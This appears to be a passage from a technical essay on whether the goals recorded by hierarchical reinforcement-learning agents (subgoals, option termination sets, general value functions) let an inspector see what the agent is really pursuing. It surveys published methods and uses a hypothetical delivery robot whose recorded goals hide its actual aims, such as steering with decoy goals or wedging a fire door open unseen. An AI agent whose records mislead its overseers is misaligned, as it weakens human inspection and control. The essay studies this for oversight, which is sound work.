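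Imitating people should discourage this, but in Ahuja and colleagues' experiments, the manager learned none of the four tasks in the time allowed when trained with only imitation or only reward. It did best when both had comparable weight. An agent without a manager, trained on the same data, learned only the two easy tasks.

Ahuja and colleagues found the instructions meaningful, then analysed them over 80 episodes. The hard tasks needed more instructions and a wider variety of them. "Drop it" was more common in these tasks, probably because the manager was correcting the worker's mistakes. "Move back" and "move forward" were also more common, perhaps because the agent had to look around for the right key. "Move back" is easy to understand, but it reveals little about what the agent is trying to achieve.

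For part of this analysis, the researchers discarded every instruction that appeared fewer than 100 times. That is sensible for describing typical behaviour, but someone looking for dangerous subgoals would most want to see the rare instructions.

Language goals have since spread to robots. *Orbis 2* (2026), which introduces a world model for driving, cites Hi Robot as an example. In that system, a model trained on images and text interprets a complex instruction and works out the next step, and a separate policy turns that step into movements.

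### Goals as steering signals

A manager can benefit from setting a goal it doesn't need the worker to reach. Suppose the delivery robot slows down as it nears its goal, and the manager wants it to pass quickly through the east doorway. The manager might learn to set a goal 20 metres beyond the doorway and replace it as soon as the robot is through. The record would correctly show what the worker was heading towards, but an inspector would be wrong to expect the robot to end up there.

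Distant goals can also make movement steadier. An error of half a metre in a goal's position can put the robot's heading off by about 27 degrees if the goal is one metre away, but by only about 3 degrees if it is ten metres away. In *Multi-Resolution Skills for HRL Agents*, Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2025) simulated a simple agent that followed slightly inaccurate goals along a path. Nearby goals made it jitter, while distant ones made it move smoothly but cut corners.

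*Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that this happens in trained agents. It plots the subgoals that two earlier systems, HIRO and RIS, set for a simulated four-legged robot, along with the robot's paths. It reports that HIRO's manager had to set distant subgoals to guide the worker, and that RIS could set subgoals the worker was unable to follow.

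The plots show that recorded goals and actual destinations can differ greatly, but not why. The HIRO result looks like steering. An unreachable goal in RIS could also come from steering, or from the manager's inaccurate estimate of what its worker can do. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could add a reachable goal that moves the worker in the same way to the manager's options and see whether it still selects the unreachable one.

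Luo and colleagues also define a measure that an inspector could use:

reachability ratio = distance to the subgoal at the end / distance to the subgoal at the start

The ratio of the worker's final distance from its subgoal to its starting distance is averaged over many attempts. It is 0 if the worker arrives, 1 if it gets no closer, and more than 1 if it moves away. A worker that starts 10 metres from its subgoal and ends 3 metres away scores 0.3. One that starts 5 metres away and ends 2 metres away scores 0.4, which counts as worse even though it finishes closer. BrHPO, the system proposed alongside this measure, penalises both the manager and the worker for high ratios. A persistently high ratio would be a reason for an inspector not to treat the recorded subgoals as destinations, though the worker might just be unskilled.

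As HIRO's worker learns, it responds differently to the same subgoal, so the manager's old experience becomes misleading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that HIRO corrects for this by replacing the subgoal in an old record with the one that would make the current worker most likely to take the recorded actions. The manager therefore learns to value a subgoal for the actions it produces, whether or not the worker reaches it. The relabelled records no longer show which subgoals the manager originally issued, so an inspector would need to save each subgoal when the manager issues it.

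The evidence on whether Director's goals are real destinations is mixed. Hafner and colleagues observed that the manager often learns to choose the most distant goals that the worker can achieve, which suggests that most of them are. Sharma and colleagues object that nothing in the design guarantees this. The goal autoencoder learns from every state in the agent's memory, regardless of where the agent is now, so the manager can pick any of them. The humanoid's open arms could be an example of steering, but the missing velocity could explain them just as well.

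### Keeping goals within reach

Sharma and colleagues later modified Director so that its manager would choose more realistic goals. They replaced the goal autoencoder with several modules that predict which states the agent could reach from its current one. Each module covers one, two, four or eight of the manager's usual intervals. The manager picks a goal from each module and then chooses which of these goals to send to the worker.

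These changes could also help an inspector, although the researchers made them to improve performance. She could see which module produced a goal and estimate roughly how soon the agent might reach it. But one module has no time limit and can produce goals unrelated to the current state. The agent relies on this module early in training and gradually shifts to the others, so an inspector would have reason to be more suspicious of goals it produces later in training.

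*SCOPE* (2025), an agent for text-based environments, checks reachability more directly. When its manager proposes a subgoal, the system simulates the worker's attempt and tests whether it would succeed within a set number of steps. The test is only as accurate as the simulation, but it measures what this particular worker can do.

Another recent design replaces the manager with a search. The system in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) searches for a sequence of large steps that its world model predicts will end near the final goal, and uses the predicted states along the way as subgoals. A second planner finds the small movements that reach the first subgoal, and the system then plans again. The researchers decode the subgoals into pictures, as Hafner and colleagues did with Director, but here a person could inspect the whole planned route instead of only the next goal,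 and could compare the predicted states with what happened.

This search is slow. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (Xiang and Liu, October 2026) replaced it with a small network that proposes a subgoal immediately. The average success rate rose by 19 to 36 percentage points on three simulated benchmarks and stayed the same on a fourth, and choosing a subgoal took less than a hundredth of the time. The network outputs a vector, which the frozen world model turns into a predicted state that serves as the subgoal. Training rewards predictions that resemble recorded experience, which should keep most subgoals realistic. But the network could still learn to produce vectors for which the world model's predictions are wrong, and a decoded picture of such a subgoal might look plausible.

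## Option termination sets

An agent built from options may have no goal vector to inspect. Each option's rule for when to stop is the closest thing it has to a recorded goal.

### The parts of an option

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the options framework. Formally, an option has three parts:

o = (I, π, β)

The *initiation set* I contains the states in which the option may start. The policy π picks the actions while the option runs. The *termination function* β gives the probability that the option stops in a given state. If β is always 0 or 1, the states where it is 1 form the termination set. For example, an option for reaching the east doorway might start anywhere on the ground floor, with β = 1 in the doorway and β = 0 elsewhere. In the usual arrangement, *call-and-return*, a higher-level policy acts as the manager and lets each option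 run until it stops.

To plan with an option, the agent needs to predict what will happen if it runs. It does this with an *option model*. The model's first half gives the probability of ending in each state, discounted for the time the option takes, and its second half gives the total reward the agent can expect on the way. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, drop the discount, which leaves an ordinary probability distribution over end states:

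P(f | s) = β(s) × [f = s] + (1 − β(s)) × Σₓ p(x | s) P(f | x)

Here s is the current state and f is a possible end state. The bracket [f = s] is 1 if they are the same state and 0 otherwise, and p(x | s) is the probability that the option's policy moves the agent from s to x in one step. The option either stops where it is or takes a step and applies the same rule again. Suppose the delivery robot moves from the lobby, where β is 0, to a landing, where β is 0.2, and then to the east doorway, where β is 1. An option that starts in the lobby then ends on the landing with probability 0.2 and in the doorway with probability 0.8.

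An inspector who looks only at the termination function β can be wrong about where an option ends. If β is also 1 in the broom cupboard, the cupboard belongs to the termination set even if the policy never takes the robot there.

Overwriting β also has a different effect from overwriting a goal vector. If the inspector replaces the east doorway with the west one in an option's termination set, the robot will still head for the east doorway, because β isn't an input to the policy, but it won't stop there. At best, then, she can use the termination set to find out what the policy learned to reach.

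### From stopping places to symbols

People often describe an action by where it ends, as in "go to the doorway" or "put the parcel on the desk", so termination sets seem a natural place to read an agent's goals. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) give this idea a mathematical basis in *From Skills to Symbols*. They ask what an agent must be able to represent to plan with its existing options. Their answer uses *symbols*, each of which names a set of states and comes with a test for whether the current state belongs to it. "Door open", for instance, names every state in which the door is open.

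Suppose the robot starts somewhere in a set of states Z and plans to run option 1 and then option 2. It can be certain of carrying out the plan if and only if two conditions hold:

1. Every state in Z is in option 1's initiation set.
2. Every state in which option 1 could end, after starting in Z, is in option 2's initiation set.

Konidaris and colleagues call the set of possible end states in the second condition the *image* of option 1 from Z. They prove that an agent can determine whether a plan of any length is feasible if it can represent each option's initiation set and compute these images. They also show that the agent needs both abilities, because any correct test has to check the same conditions for each pair of successive options.

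The image can be complicated because where an option ends may depend on where it starts. One example is an option to walk through whichever door the robot is facing. The description is much simpler for options that reach the same small set of states from any permitted start. The agent can then replace the images with a single *effect set*, which contains every state in which the option could end. It needs only two symbols for each option, one for the initiation set and one for the effect set.

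The effect set can be a safe substitute without matching perfectly, as long as it never changes the conclusion about whether another option can follow. In a simulated playroom, for example, an option moves the agent's hand to within 0.05 units of a red button, and the hand stops on whichever side it came from. The exact end state depends on the start, but the agent can press the button either way.

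These results are encouraging for an inspector because she might understand the sets that an agent needs for planning. Konidaris and colleagues show one such symbol that a real robot learned from its sensors. It indicates that a cupboard door is open, and the robot needs this information before it can pick up a bottle inside. For options that change only part of the world, they also use a *mask*, a list of the state variables that an option changes. If the fire door's position appeared in the mask of an option for reaching the east doorway, the inspector would have a good reason to investigate.

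But the theorem guarantees only that the agent can tell whether one option can follow another, without knowing what either is for. It also takes the options as given, so it can't guarantee that an agent's learned options will have small, recognisable effect sets. *Learning Portable Representations* points out that the learned symbols are also specific to the current task. An inspector might have to work out a new vocabulary each time the robot changed jobs.

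### When nobody chooses the subgoal

Klissarov and colleagues note that the definition of an option doesn't require it to pursue any objective. Many methods add one. In *Successor Options* (Tomar, Ramesh and Ravindran, 2019), the agent groups states that tend to lead to the same places, picks a landmark state from each group, and rewards an option for approaching that landmark. The option stops when its value function predicts no further gain. Here the termination set does record a goal, because the agent chose the landmark first and derived the stopping rule from it.

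Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, took the opposite approach. The designers specify how many options they want, and the agent learns the policies and termination functions together by maximising the task reward. No part of the system chooses a subgoal. Whether an option should stop in a state depends on its *advantage* there:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

Q(s, o) is the expected future reward if the agent continues with option o, and V(s) is the expected future reward if it chooses an option again. Training raises the probability of stopping when the advantage, Q(s, o) − V(s), is negative and lowers it when the advantage is positive.

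The stopping places can still look like goals. When Bacon and colleagues trained agents in a gridworld of four connected rooms, the options were more likely to stop near doorways, although nobody had specified doorways as subgoals. The task's first goal was in one doorway, but the others carried no reward of their own. The options presumably stopped near them because a doorway is a good place to change direction. A map of the termination probabilities shows where the agent tends to choose its next option, but a person could easily conclude from it that the agent was trying to reach doorways.

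Bacon and colleagues also found a two-option agent easy to interpret in the video game Seaquest, because one option specialised in moving up and the other in moving down. Where the options stopped contributed little to their interpretability.

Harutyunyan and colleagues report that the options tend to collapse into single actions late in training. Single actions are enough to solve any task, so maximising reward gives the agent no lasting reason to commit to anything longer. The advantage formula also favours stopping. If the agent always picks the option with the highest Q, then V equals that highest Q, and no option can have an advantage above zero. Training can then raise the termination probabilities but never lower them. The researchers partly blame noise in the value estimates, which can make another option look slightly better when it isn't. Once an option has collapsed, it stops in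 every state, so its termination set covers the whole building and the inspector can't infer a goal from it.

Bacon and colleagues counteracted the shrinking in their video-game experiments by adding 0.01 to the advantage. Suppose an option is worth 0.800 and a fresh choice is worth 0.805. The advantage is −0.005, so training would make the option more likely to stop, but the extra 0.01 turns it into +0.005 and the option lasts longer. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, derive such a margin from a *deliberation cost*, η, which the agent pays whenever it switches options. If an option continues with the same probability κ at every step, and γ is the discount factor, its average cost per step is:

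η × (1 − γκ)

With γ = 0.99, the penalty per step is η for an option that stops after every action, about 0.11η for one that continues with probability 0.9, and 0.01η for one that never stops.

Harb and colleagues argue that longer options are easier to interpret because each option's name covers more of what the agent does. That is true up to a point, but an option that never stopped, and so had an empty termination set, would put all of the agent's behaviour under one name without making it easier to interpret.

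Harutyunyan and colleagues trained agents with a deliberation cost in the four-rooms environment, moving the goal among eight locations. The options tended to end up with a termination probability of 0 in every state or 1 in every state. The researchers were comparing these agents with their own new method, so they had some interest in the result. However, Doina Precup co-wrote this paper and both of the earlier ones, so they probably didn't misunderstand the older approach.

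The option-critic's stopping rule is still used. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) draws on it for mixture-of-experts models, networks that send each input to a few of many specialised parts.

### Predictable endings

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted each option to end in a small, predictable set of states. Their algorithm, the Termination Critic, trains the termination function separately from the task reward. It minimises the *entropy* of the final state, a measure of how uncertain the ending is:

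H = −Σ p(f) log₂ p(f)

Here p(f) is the probability that the option ends in state f. If the option always ends in the east doorway, the entropy is 0 bits. If it is equally likely to end in any of eight places, the entropy is 3 bits. If it ends in the doorway 90% of the time and the remaining 10% is split evenly among the other seven places, the entropy is about 0.75 bits.

The entropy calculation pools all the states from which the option starts. Suppose an option always takes the robot from the mailroom to the east doorway and from the lobby to the lifts, and starts equally often in each. The entropy would be 1 bit, even though the starting point determines where the option ends. The entropy is 0 bits only if the option ends in the same place from every start. This property also makes Konidaris and colleagues' planning symbols simple.

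In the four rooms, the method's options usually stopped in small, distinct regions, though not always in just one. The agents also learned faster than those with a deliberation cost, and options with more predictable endings were generally more useful for planning. These termination sets would be easier to inspect than ones that include every state or none.

A predictable ending can still be harmful. An option scores a perfect 0 bits if it always ends in the same state, whether in the east doorway, in the broom cupboard, or beside the fire door with the door wedged open. Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't depend on which state the option ends in, so where it ends depends on how learning unfolds. In a small test world, the algorithm concentrated termination on the state the agent visited most, provided the initial termination probability there wasn't too low.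 A delivery robot could therefore learn to stop at the fire door because it passes there on most trips.

An option's termination set is not necessarily its goal. In the Termination Critic, the option's policy learns from the task reward and receives no extra reward for ending in the chosen state. Even a termination set that is small, easy to find and easy to understand could just be a place the agent often passes through on its way to something else.

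The algorithm also relies on every option stopping eventually. An option that never stops has no final state, so its entropy is meaningless, and a calculation that ignores this could treat the option as perfectly predictable. This did not happen with the trained options in the experiments, but Harutyunyan and colleagues say that preventing it in general is still an open problem.

### Two routes to the same hallway

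Even if an option does aim for its stopping place, the termination set doesn't show how it gets there. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in a gridworld with two rooms joined by a single hallway cell. The agent starts in one room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Each step in a grey area between the start and the hallway gives a reward of −1, and all other steps give 0. The discount factor is 0.99.

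The best route goes around the grey area and reaches the goal on the eighteenth step, so the discounted return from the start is 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843. This return is for the whole trip to the goal, of which the hallway is only a part. Crossing even one grey cell would bring a penalty that outweighs the goal's reward, because the agent would receive the penalty earlier and so discount it less.

Two options can both stop in the hallway but take different routes. The first takes the shortest path, straight through the grey area. The second goes around it to collect as much of the task reward as it can on the way. Both termination sets contain the hallway, so reading only those sets gives no reason to prefer either option. When Sutton and colleagues gave the agent accurate models of its options, it planned much faster with the second option than with single actions alone, whereas the first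 slowed it down.

The part of the option model that predicts where an option ends doesn't reveal the problem either. Without discounting, it predicts that both options are certain to end in the hallway. With discounting, it gives the shortest path a higher number because that path takes less time. The part that predicts reward does distinguish the options, as do the signals they learned to maximise (called cumulants in work on general value functions).

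All of this depends on the designers having penalised the grey area. If it were a flower bed that they forgot to penalise, the option that respects the task reward would gain nothing by taking the detour, and the model would predict no penalty for crushing the flowers. Removing the flower bed from the termination set would only stop the robot from ending there, so it could still drive through.

Lasting damage may be easier to find than harm that happens during the trip. A state can describe the whole building, so if an option always leaves the fire door wedged open, every state in its effect set will include the open door. However, the robot has to be able to sense the door, and the inspector has to look at the complete end state. If the robot frightens someone in the corridor and then stops in the usual doorway, the end state may be the same as on any other trip.

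### Why an option stopped

An option can also stop for reasons unrelated to reaching a goal, the simplest being that it ran out of time. Designers often set a maximum number of steps, and Klissarov and colleagues describe an alternative in which the option has the same small chance of stopping at every step. With a chance of 1 in 50, an option lasts 50 steps on average, but about 36% of runs last longer. This termination function has the same value in every state, so it can't be used to identify a goal. If the robot's time runs out beside the broom cupboard, the option model will still include the cupboard as one of the places where the option ends.

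An agent can also abandon an option through *interruption*, which happens whenever choosing afresh is worth more than continuing, that is, whenever the option's advantage is negative. For example, a robot heading for the lifts might pass the fire door and switch to an option for wedging it open because it now expects more reward from doing so. An inspector who saw only that the first option ended at the fire door might wrongly conclude that the door was that option's goal. The ending is still a warning sign, but about the option the robot chose next.

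The option-critic learns a gradual version of interruption, in which the probability of terminating an option rises where switching to another looks worthwhile. A high probability does not mean that the option has succeeded, whereas in Successor Options, stopping normally means that the option has reached its landmark. The two termination functions could look identical on a map of the environment, so an inspector would need to know how the agent learned them to interpret either one.

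Designers could make this easier by having the agent log why each option stopped and which one it chose next. Suppose in 100 runs of an option for reaching the lifts, the robot arrives 70 times, runs out of time 20 times and switches to something else 10 times. The inspector could set aside the 20 timeouts and examine the 10 switches. The log would help less with an ordinary option-critic agent, because its options have no goal to reach and every stop would be recorded as a switch.

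## General value functions as statements of a goal

A general value function (GVF) can record what an option's policy learned to maximise as well as where the option stops.

An ordinary value function predicts future reward. Sutton and colleagues extend it in three ways. The agent can add up any signal, the *cumulant* c, in place of reward. It can stop adding before the task ends, with a probability β that depends on the state. When it stops, it can add a final amount, the *stopping value* z. If the agent starts in state s, follows a policy π and stops after K steps, the GVF is:

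v(s) = E[c(S₁) + γc(S₂) + … + γᴷ⁻¹c(S_K) + γᴷ⁻¹z(S_K)]

S₁, S₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over all the ways the trip could go. Suppose c is 1 whenever the delivery robot's light sensor is lit, z is 2 in the east doorway, and γ is 0.9. If the sensor is lit for three steps and the robot stops in the doorway on the third, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + (0.81 × 2), or 4.33.

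### Predictions and goals

A GVF with all four parts fixed (the policy, the cumulant, the stopping function and the stopping value) only predicts what will happen if the agent behaves in a certain way, so it is not a goal. The agent turns it into a subtask by fixing only the cumulant and the stopping value, then searching for the policy and stopping function that maximize v. The resulting policy and stopping function form an option.

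An inspector therefore needs to know how the agent uses a GVF as well as what the GVF contains. Suppose she finds a cumulant that is 1 whenever the fire door is open. If the robot only predicts this signal, it may be learning when the route is clear, but if it maximises the same signal, it will try to keep the door open.

The definition is also very broad. Sutton and colleagues point out that it covers all the common kinds of subtask, including those based on curiosity, and that methods for discovering options differ only in the cumulants and stopping values they choose. Even the designers' task is a special case, in which the cumulant is the reward and the agent may not stop early. An inspector therefore has to read the cumulant and stopping value of each GVF to learn anything about the agent's goals.

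Some general value functions are easy to read as goals. For the subtask of reaching the east doorway by the shortest path, the designers set the cumulant to −1 on every step, and the stopping value to 0 in the doorway and minus infinity everywhere else. Anyone who knows the notation can see that the robot should get to the doorway as fast as it can and must not stop anywhere else.

### Attaining a feature

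Sutton and colleagues prefer a kind of subtask that is harder to read. They assume that the agent describes each state by a list of numbers, x, called *features*. The agent estimates the value of a state by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results, which they write as w·x. From any feature i, it can then create a *reward-respecting subtask of feature attainment*. The cumulant is the ordinary task reward, and the stopping value is:

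z = w·x − wᵢxᵢ + bᵢxᵢ

This is the estimated value of the state, except that the agent replaces the usual weight of feature i, wᵢ, with a more optimistic *bonus weight*, bᵢ. The resulting option should collect a lot of reward on the way and stop where feature i is high.

Suppose two features have weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and the robot is in a state where their values are 1 and 0.8. The estimated value of the state is 0.3 + 0.08 = 0.38. For a subtask based on feature 2 with a bonus weight of 1.0, the agent subtracts 0.08 and adds 0.8, so the stopping value is 1.10. Of this, 0.72 is a bonus for feature 2, and the other 0.38 is the state's original estimated value.

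The inspector can read all of these numbers and still not know what the robot's goal is, because she doesn't know what feature 2 detects. Sutton and colleagues allow features to come from an expert or from the hidden units of a neural network, which are numbers the network computes between its input and output. A hidden unit might respond to doorways, to shadows on the floor, or to a mixture that has no name. She could look through recorded states in which feature 2 was high and guess what they have in common, but several guesses might fit.

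Even if she knew that feature 2 detected doorways, "reach a doorway" would be only a rough summary of the goal. A state where feature 1 is 2 and feature 2 is 0.5 also has a stopping value of 1.10, so the option would gain just as much by stopping there, even though feature 2 is lower. The subtask also changes as the agent learns. If the weight of feature 1 rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the stopping value of the original state rises from 1.10 to 1.30, although nobody has changed the bonus weight or the feature.

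The option stops if the stopping value of the current state is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing. In the two-room gridworld, Sutton and colleagues trained an option to attain the feature for the hallway, and it learned to stop at both the hallway and the task's final goal. From cells in the second room near the hallway, it went back to the hallway to collect the bonus, but from cells nearer the goal, it went to the goal. An inspector who labelled this option "go to the hallway" would therefore mispredict its behaviour from the cells nearer the goal.

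The size of the bonus also affects the option's behaviour. Sutton and colleagues trained the same hallway option with bonus weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. With a weight of 1, the option went round the grey area, where each step gives a reward of −1. With a weight of 100, it took the shortest path to the hallway, and with a weight of 10 its behaviour was in between. With a weight of 0.1, it still avoided the grey area, but in the second room it headed more for the goal. A discount factor of 0.99 helps explain this, because each step of delay reduces the bonus by about 1%. That is a loss of 0.01 for a bonus of 1 but about 1 for a bonus of 100, as much as the penalty for a step through the grey area.

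This experiment is also decent evidence that the record is faithful, because the researchers got different behaviour when they changed one number in the subtask and trained the option again. But the cumulant and the stopping value, like the termination function, aren't inputs to a finished option's policy, so changing them wouldn't redirect the robot until it had learned a new option.

### OaK's cycle

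Feature attainment matters for Sutton's OaK architecture because it gives an agent an automatic way to produce subgoals. Each new feature can become a new subtask. In detail, OaK's cycle works like this:

1. **Feature.** The agent constructs a feature of the state, such as a hidden unit that responds to doorways.
2. **Subtask.** It chooses a bonus weight for the feature, and this fixes the stopping value. The subtask is worth posing only if the feature's usual weight varies. A doorway to the east wing, for example, might be valuable on days when most parcels go there and worthless on others. The agent sets the bonus weight to one of the higher values, so that it has an option ready for the good days.
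3. **Option.** It learns a policy and a stopping rule that solve the subtask.
4. **Model.** It learns to predict how much reward the option will collect and what the features will be when it stops.
5. **Plan.** It uses these predictions to compare its options and single actions, and updates its estimates of how valuable each state is.

Sutton and colleagues ran steps 2 to 5 in the two-room gridworld. They supplied one feature for each of the 72 cells, so every feature had an obvious meaning. The agent learned the hallway option while moving at random. It then learned models of the option and of the agent's four single actions from another 50,000 random steps, though it could plan nearly as well after about 20,000.

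An agent of this kind can thus finish learning an option without ever running it. An inspector could then examine the subtask and the option before the agent acts on either. But she couldn't learn about such options by watching the agent, because it would be following some other policy at the time.

She would also have to pick out the goals from a much larger number of predictions, because an option's model consists of GVFs too. One of them adds up the reward, and each of the others predicts one feature at the moment the option stops. With 72 features, the model of the hallway option has 73 GVFs, none of which the agent tries to maximise. Only the GVF for the subtask specifies a goal. The gridworld program keeps the subtask's GVF and the model's GVFs in separate places in the code, so she could tell them apart if she knew the design.

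In a larger gridworld with four rooms and unreliable movement, the agent planned faster with reward-respecting options than with shortest-path options, options from the option-critic, or *eigenoptions*. An eigenoption's cumulant is the change in the features along a direction that the agent computes from how the cells connect. Planning with single actions started slowly but ended slightly ahead of the others, although Sutton and colleagues caution that this lead may not be significant.

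The gridworlds leave out the parts of OaK that would make it hard to inspect. The agent constructed no features and went through the steps in sequence, whereas OaK is meant to run all the steps at once, continually. Sutton and colleagues call feature attainment arguably the newest and least proven idea in their work. They also want the later steps to influence the first, so that the agent keeps the features that turn out to be useful for planning. That criterion doesn't favour features that people understand, and a feature's meaning could also change as learning continued.

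### Predictions that people chose

People can understand a GVF most easily if they chose the signal it adds up. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, built agents around this idea. The designers list features that mean something to them, such as fuel use or whether a spacecraft lands safely. For each action it could take, the agent predicts how much of every feature would accumulate if it took that action and then followed its usual policy. A second network, the *combining function*, turns these predictions into a single score, and the agent picks the action with the highest score:

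score(state, action) = C(predictions for that action)

The agent's goal lies partly in the predictions and partly in the combining function C. The agent uses the predictions to compare actions, and C determines how much each prediction counts.

Lin and colleagues' agent has to base its choice of action on the predictions. If they had trained an ordinary agent and added the predictions afterwards, it might have chosen its actions for reasons unrelated to them. Learning from reward changes the combining function but not the prediction network. This protects the meaning of the predictions, much as freezing a worker protects the meaning of English instructions.

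Lin and colleagues explain why the agent prefers one action to another by dividing the difference between the two actions' scores among the features. Suppose the delivery robot prefers the corridor to the lobby by 0.2. A faster delivery might contribute +0.5, lower battery use +0.1, and more near-misses with people −0.4. The contributions must add up to the actual difference for Lin and colleagues to call the explanation *sound*.

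A full list would overwhelm people when there are dozens of features, so Lin and colleagues also compute a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of positive contributions that outweighs all the negative ones. In the example, it contains only the faster delivery, since 0.5 is more than 0.4. That is a fair summary of why the robot chose the corridor, but it omits the near-misses, so an inspector concerned with safety, who would most want to know about them, would need the full list.

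They tested the design in three simulated worlds: landing a spacecraft, balancing a pole on a cart, and a two-player strategy game called Tug of War. In the first two, it learned as well as standard agents. In Tug of War, an agent with 17 features won nearly every game by the end of training and was more stable than the standard agents. An agent with the same network but no training on the named features never learned to play when all its information had to pass through 17 unlabelled numbers. So the named predictions did not reduce performance in these tests, and they may have improved it.

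The explanations also revealed mistakes. When the cart was near the right-hand edge of its track, the agent pushed it left, and the explanation gave the cart's position as the main reason. Lin and colleagues then put the cart near the left-hand edge. The agent still pushed left, towards the edge, and the explanation was now about keeping the pole upright. The agent had apparently not learned how dangerous the left edge was.

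In one game of Tug of War, the enemy was attacking in the bottom lane and the agent had plenty of money to defend it, but it bought only one building and lost. The explanation showed that the agent predicted it would do a lot of damage in the top lane later. It had also correctly predicted that a bigger purchase would defend the bottom lane, but gave this too little weight. The agent had trained against only one opponent, which had probably never beaten it that way.

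These cases are promising because the explanations revealed specific faults that more varied training could fix. But the people reading the explanations had built the agents and chosen the features. Lin and colleagues left it to future work to test whether the explanations help other people find flaws or understand an agent better. They did check the predictions against simulations of the agent's later behavior, and the errors were small by the end of training. The test states came from the agent's own play, however, so the predictions could be less accurate in situations it rarely met.

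This record comes closest to being complete of those described so far, because anything that affects the agent's choice must pass through the named predictions. Like Director's easily read goal of a higher score in Pong, it still doesn't rule out harmful means. If no feature mentions the fire door, a decision to wedge it open would show up only as an accurate prediction of more deliveries.

The agent also can't go beyond the list of features it was given. Lin and colleagues argue that good explanations are often worth the work of writing the list, and that many applications already have suitable features. This is reasonable for a spacecraft with a known task, but Sutton wants an agent that finds its own features.

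### Questions that an agent makes up

Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, had agents discover the cumulants instead. They call a cumulant and its discount factor a question, and the prediction an answer. The method works as follows:

1. A *question network* looks at a few observations that came after a given moment and computes a set of cumulants from them. In the video-game experiments it also sets the discount factors.
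2. The agent practises its main task and, at the same time, learns to predict the cumulants. Both kinds of learning can shape its internal representation of the state.
3. After several such updates, the algorithm works out how a small change to the question network would have affected the agent's progress on the main task. It then adjusts the questions in the direction that would have helped.

The quantity in the last step is a *meta-gradient*, a gradient that passes through the learning process. When it covered only one or two updates, the agent learned nothing useful in a small gridworld.

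In the strictest test, only the predictions could shape the agent's representation of the state. The agent still learned optimal policies in two gridworlds and did about as well on Atari games as a leading agent of the time. Its gridworld policies were notably worse when the questions came from a random, untrained network. Veeriah and colleagues also tested a more usual set-up, where the main task shaped the representation too, on the ten games in which an established set of hand-designed questions had helped most. The discovered questions brought large gains in six games, small gains in two and losses in two.

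These results all concern task scores, so they show that the questions were useful to the agent but not that anyone could understand them. An inspector would usually have had to interpret 128 cumulants, each computed by a neural network from several future observations. The cumulants also kept changing during training, partly because the question network was still learning and partly because changes in the agent's behaviour changed what it observed.

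Someone who could read the agent's questions still couldn't tell from them what the agent was after. The agent predicts the cumulants without trying to maximise them, and it doesn't use the question network or the predictions to choose its actions. Deleting both after training wouldn't change its behaviour. The questions are at most a clue to what was useful for the agent to represent. A delivery robot might learn to predict a fire door's position because this helps it choose a route, without having any goal of moving the door.

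### Tying cumulants to objects

Nath, Subbaraj and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels*, note that the earlier work lacked interpretability, and they try to fix this by linking each learned cumulant to an object. Their system first divides the camera image into *slots*. It learns to do this by reconstructing the image, which encourages each slot to capture a different object. A small network then computes one cumulant from each slot, and the system trains this network on the main task's reward, as Veeriah and colleagues did. The agent uses the resulting predictions as inputs when choosing actions.

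In one test world, the agent had to collect a red object and then a blue one. Nath and colleagues kept both objects still, placed the agent in each cell in turn, and mapped each prediction. The prediction from each object's slot was highest near that object. They conclude that the predictions had come to measure something like distance to each object.

The maps are much easier to read than 128 unlabelled cumulants because an inspector knows which object each prediction concerns. But they show only the predictions, not the cumulants behind them. A prediction could be high near the red object because the cumulant rewards touching it, being close to it, or something that happens after the agent collects it. The maps also don't show whether the agent is pursuing any of these outcomes, since a high prediction could lead it to approach an object or to avoid it. Nath and colleagues interpreted the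 maps themselves, already knowing which slot had captured which object, and didn't test whether other people would read them the same way.

The object labels depend on the slots. Nath and colleagues warn that the slots can fail on small or constantly moving objects, and that objects of similar colour may share a slot. If the fire door were the same grey as the wall, a robot might have one cumulant for both.

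The method learned faster than the other methods when the objects moved to new positions after every attempt, and it earned more reward when the agent met a new level of a video game each time. But when the researchers compared different sources of predictions as inputs for the agent, the hand-made ones worked best. For the object-collecting world, these gave 1 for reaching the red object and 1 for each of the corridors. So where people know the task well enough to write such a list, the agent may be readable without losing any performance. The comparison doesn't help with tasks where nobody knows what to put on the list.

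### One number for many events

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) raise a more basic objection, which applies however clearly people can name the cumulant. In *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, they argue that value functions are hard to interpret because they merge different events into one expected total. Suppose the reward is 1 for a delivery and −1 for knocking somebody over, with no discounting. A robot that delivers half its parcels and never hits anyone then has the same value, 0.5, as a robot that delivers 75% of its parcels and knocks somebody over on the other 25% of its trips.

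They propose agents that don't use reward. Designers specify which states achieve a goal and which violate a constraint. The agent then looks for the policy most likely to achieve the goal without a violation, and prefers faster policies when several are equally likely to succeed. In the process, it computes a *state-time option kernel*, which gives the probability of ending in each state at each time.

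For one option, the kernel might contain three entries: a 70% chance of reaching the desk after 200 steps, a 20% chance of reaching it after 230 steps, and a 10% chance of running out of battery in the corridor after 150. The probabilities add up to 1, and the robot succeeds 90% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a delivery and a discount factor of 0.99, an ordinary value function would reduce all this to about 0.11, a number that is easy to calculate from the kernel but not enough to recover it.

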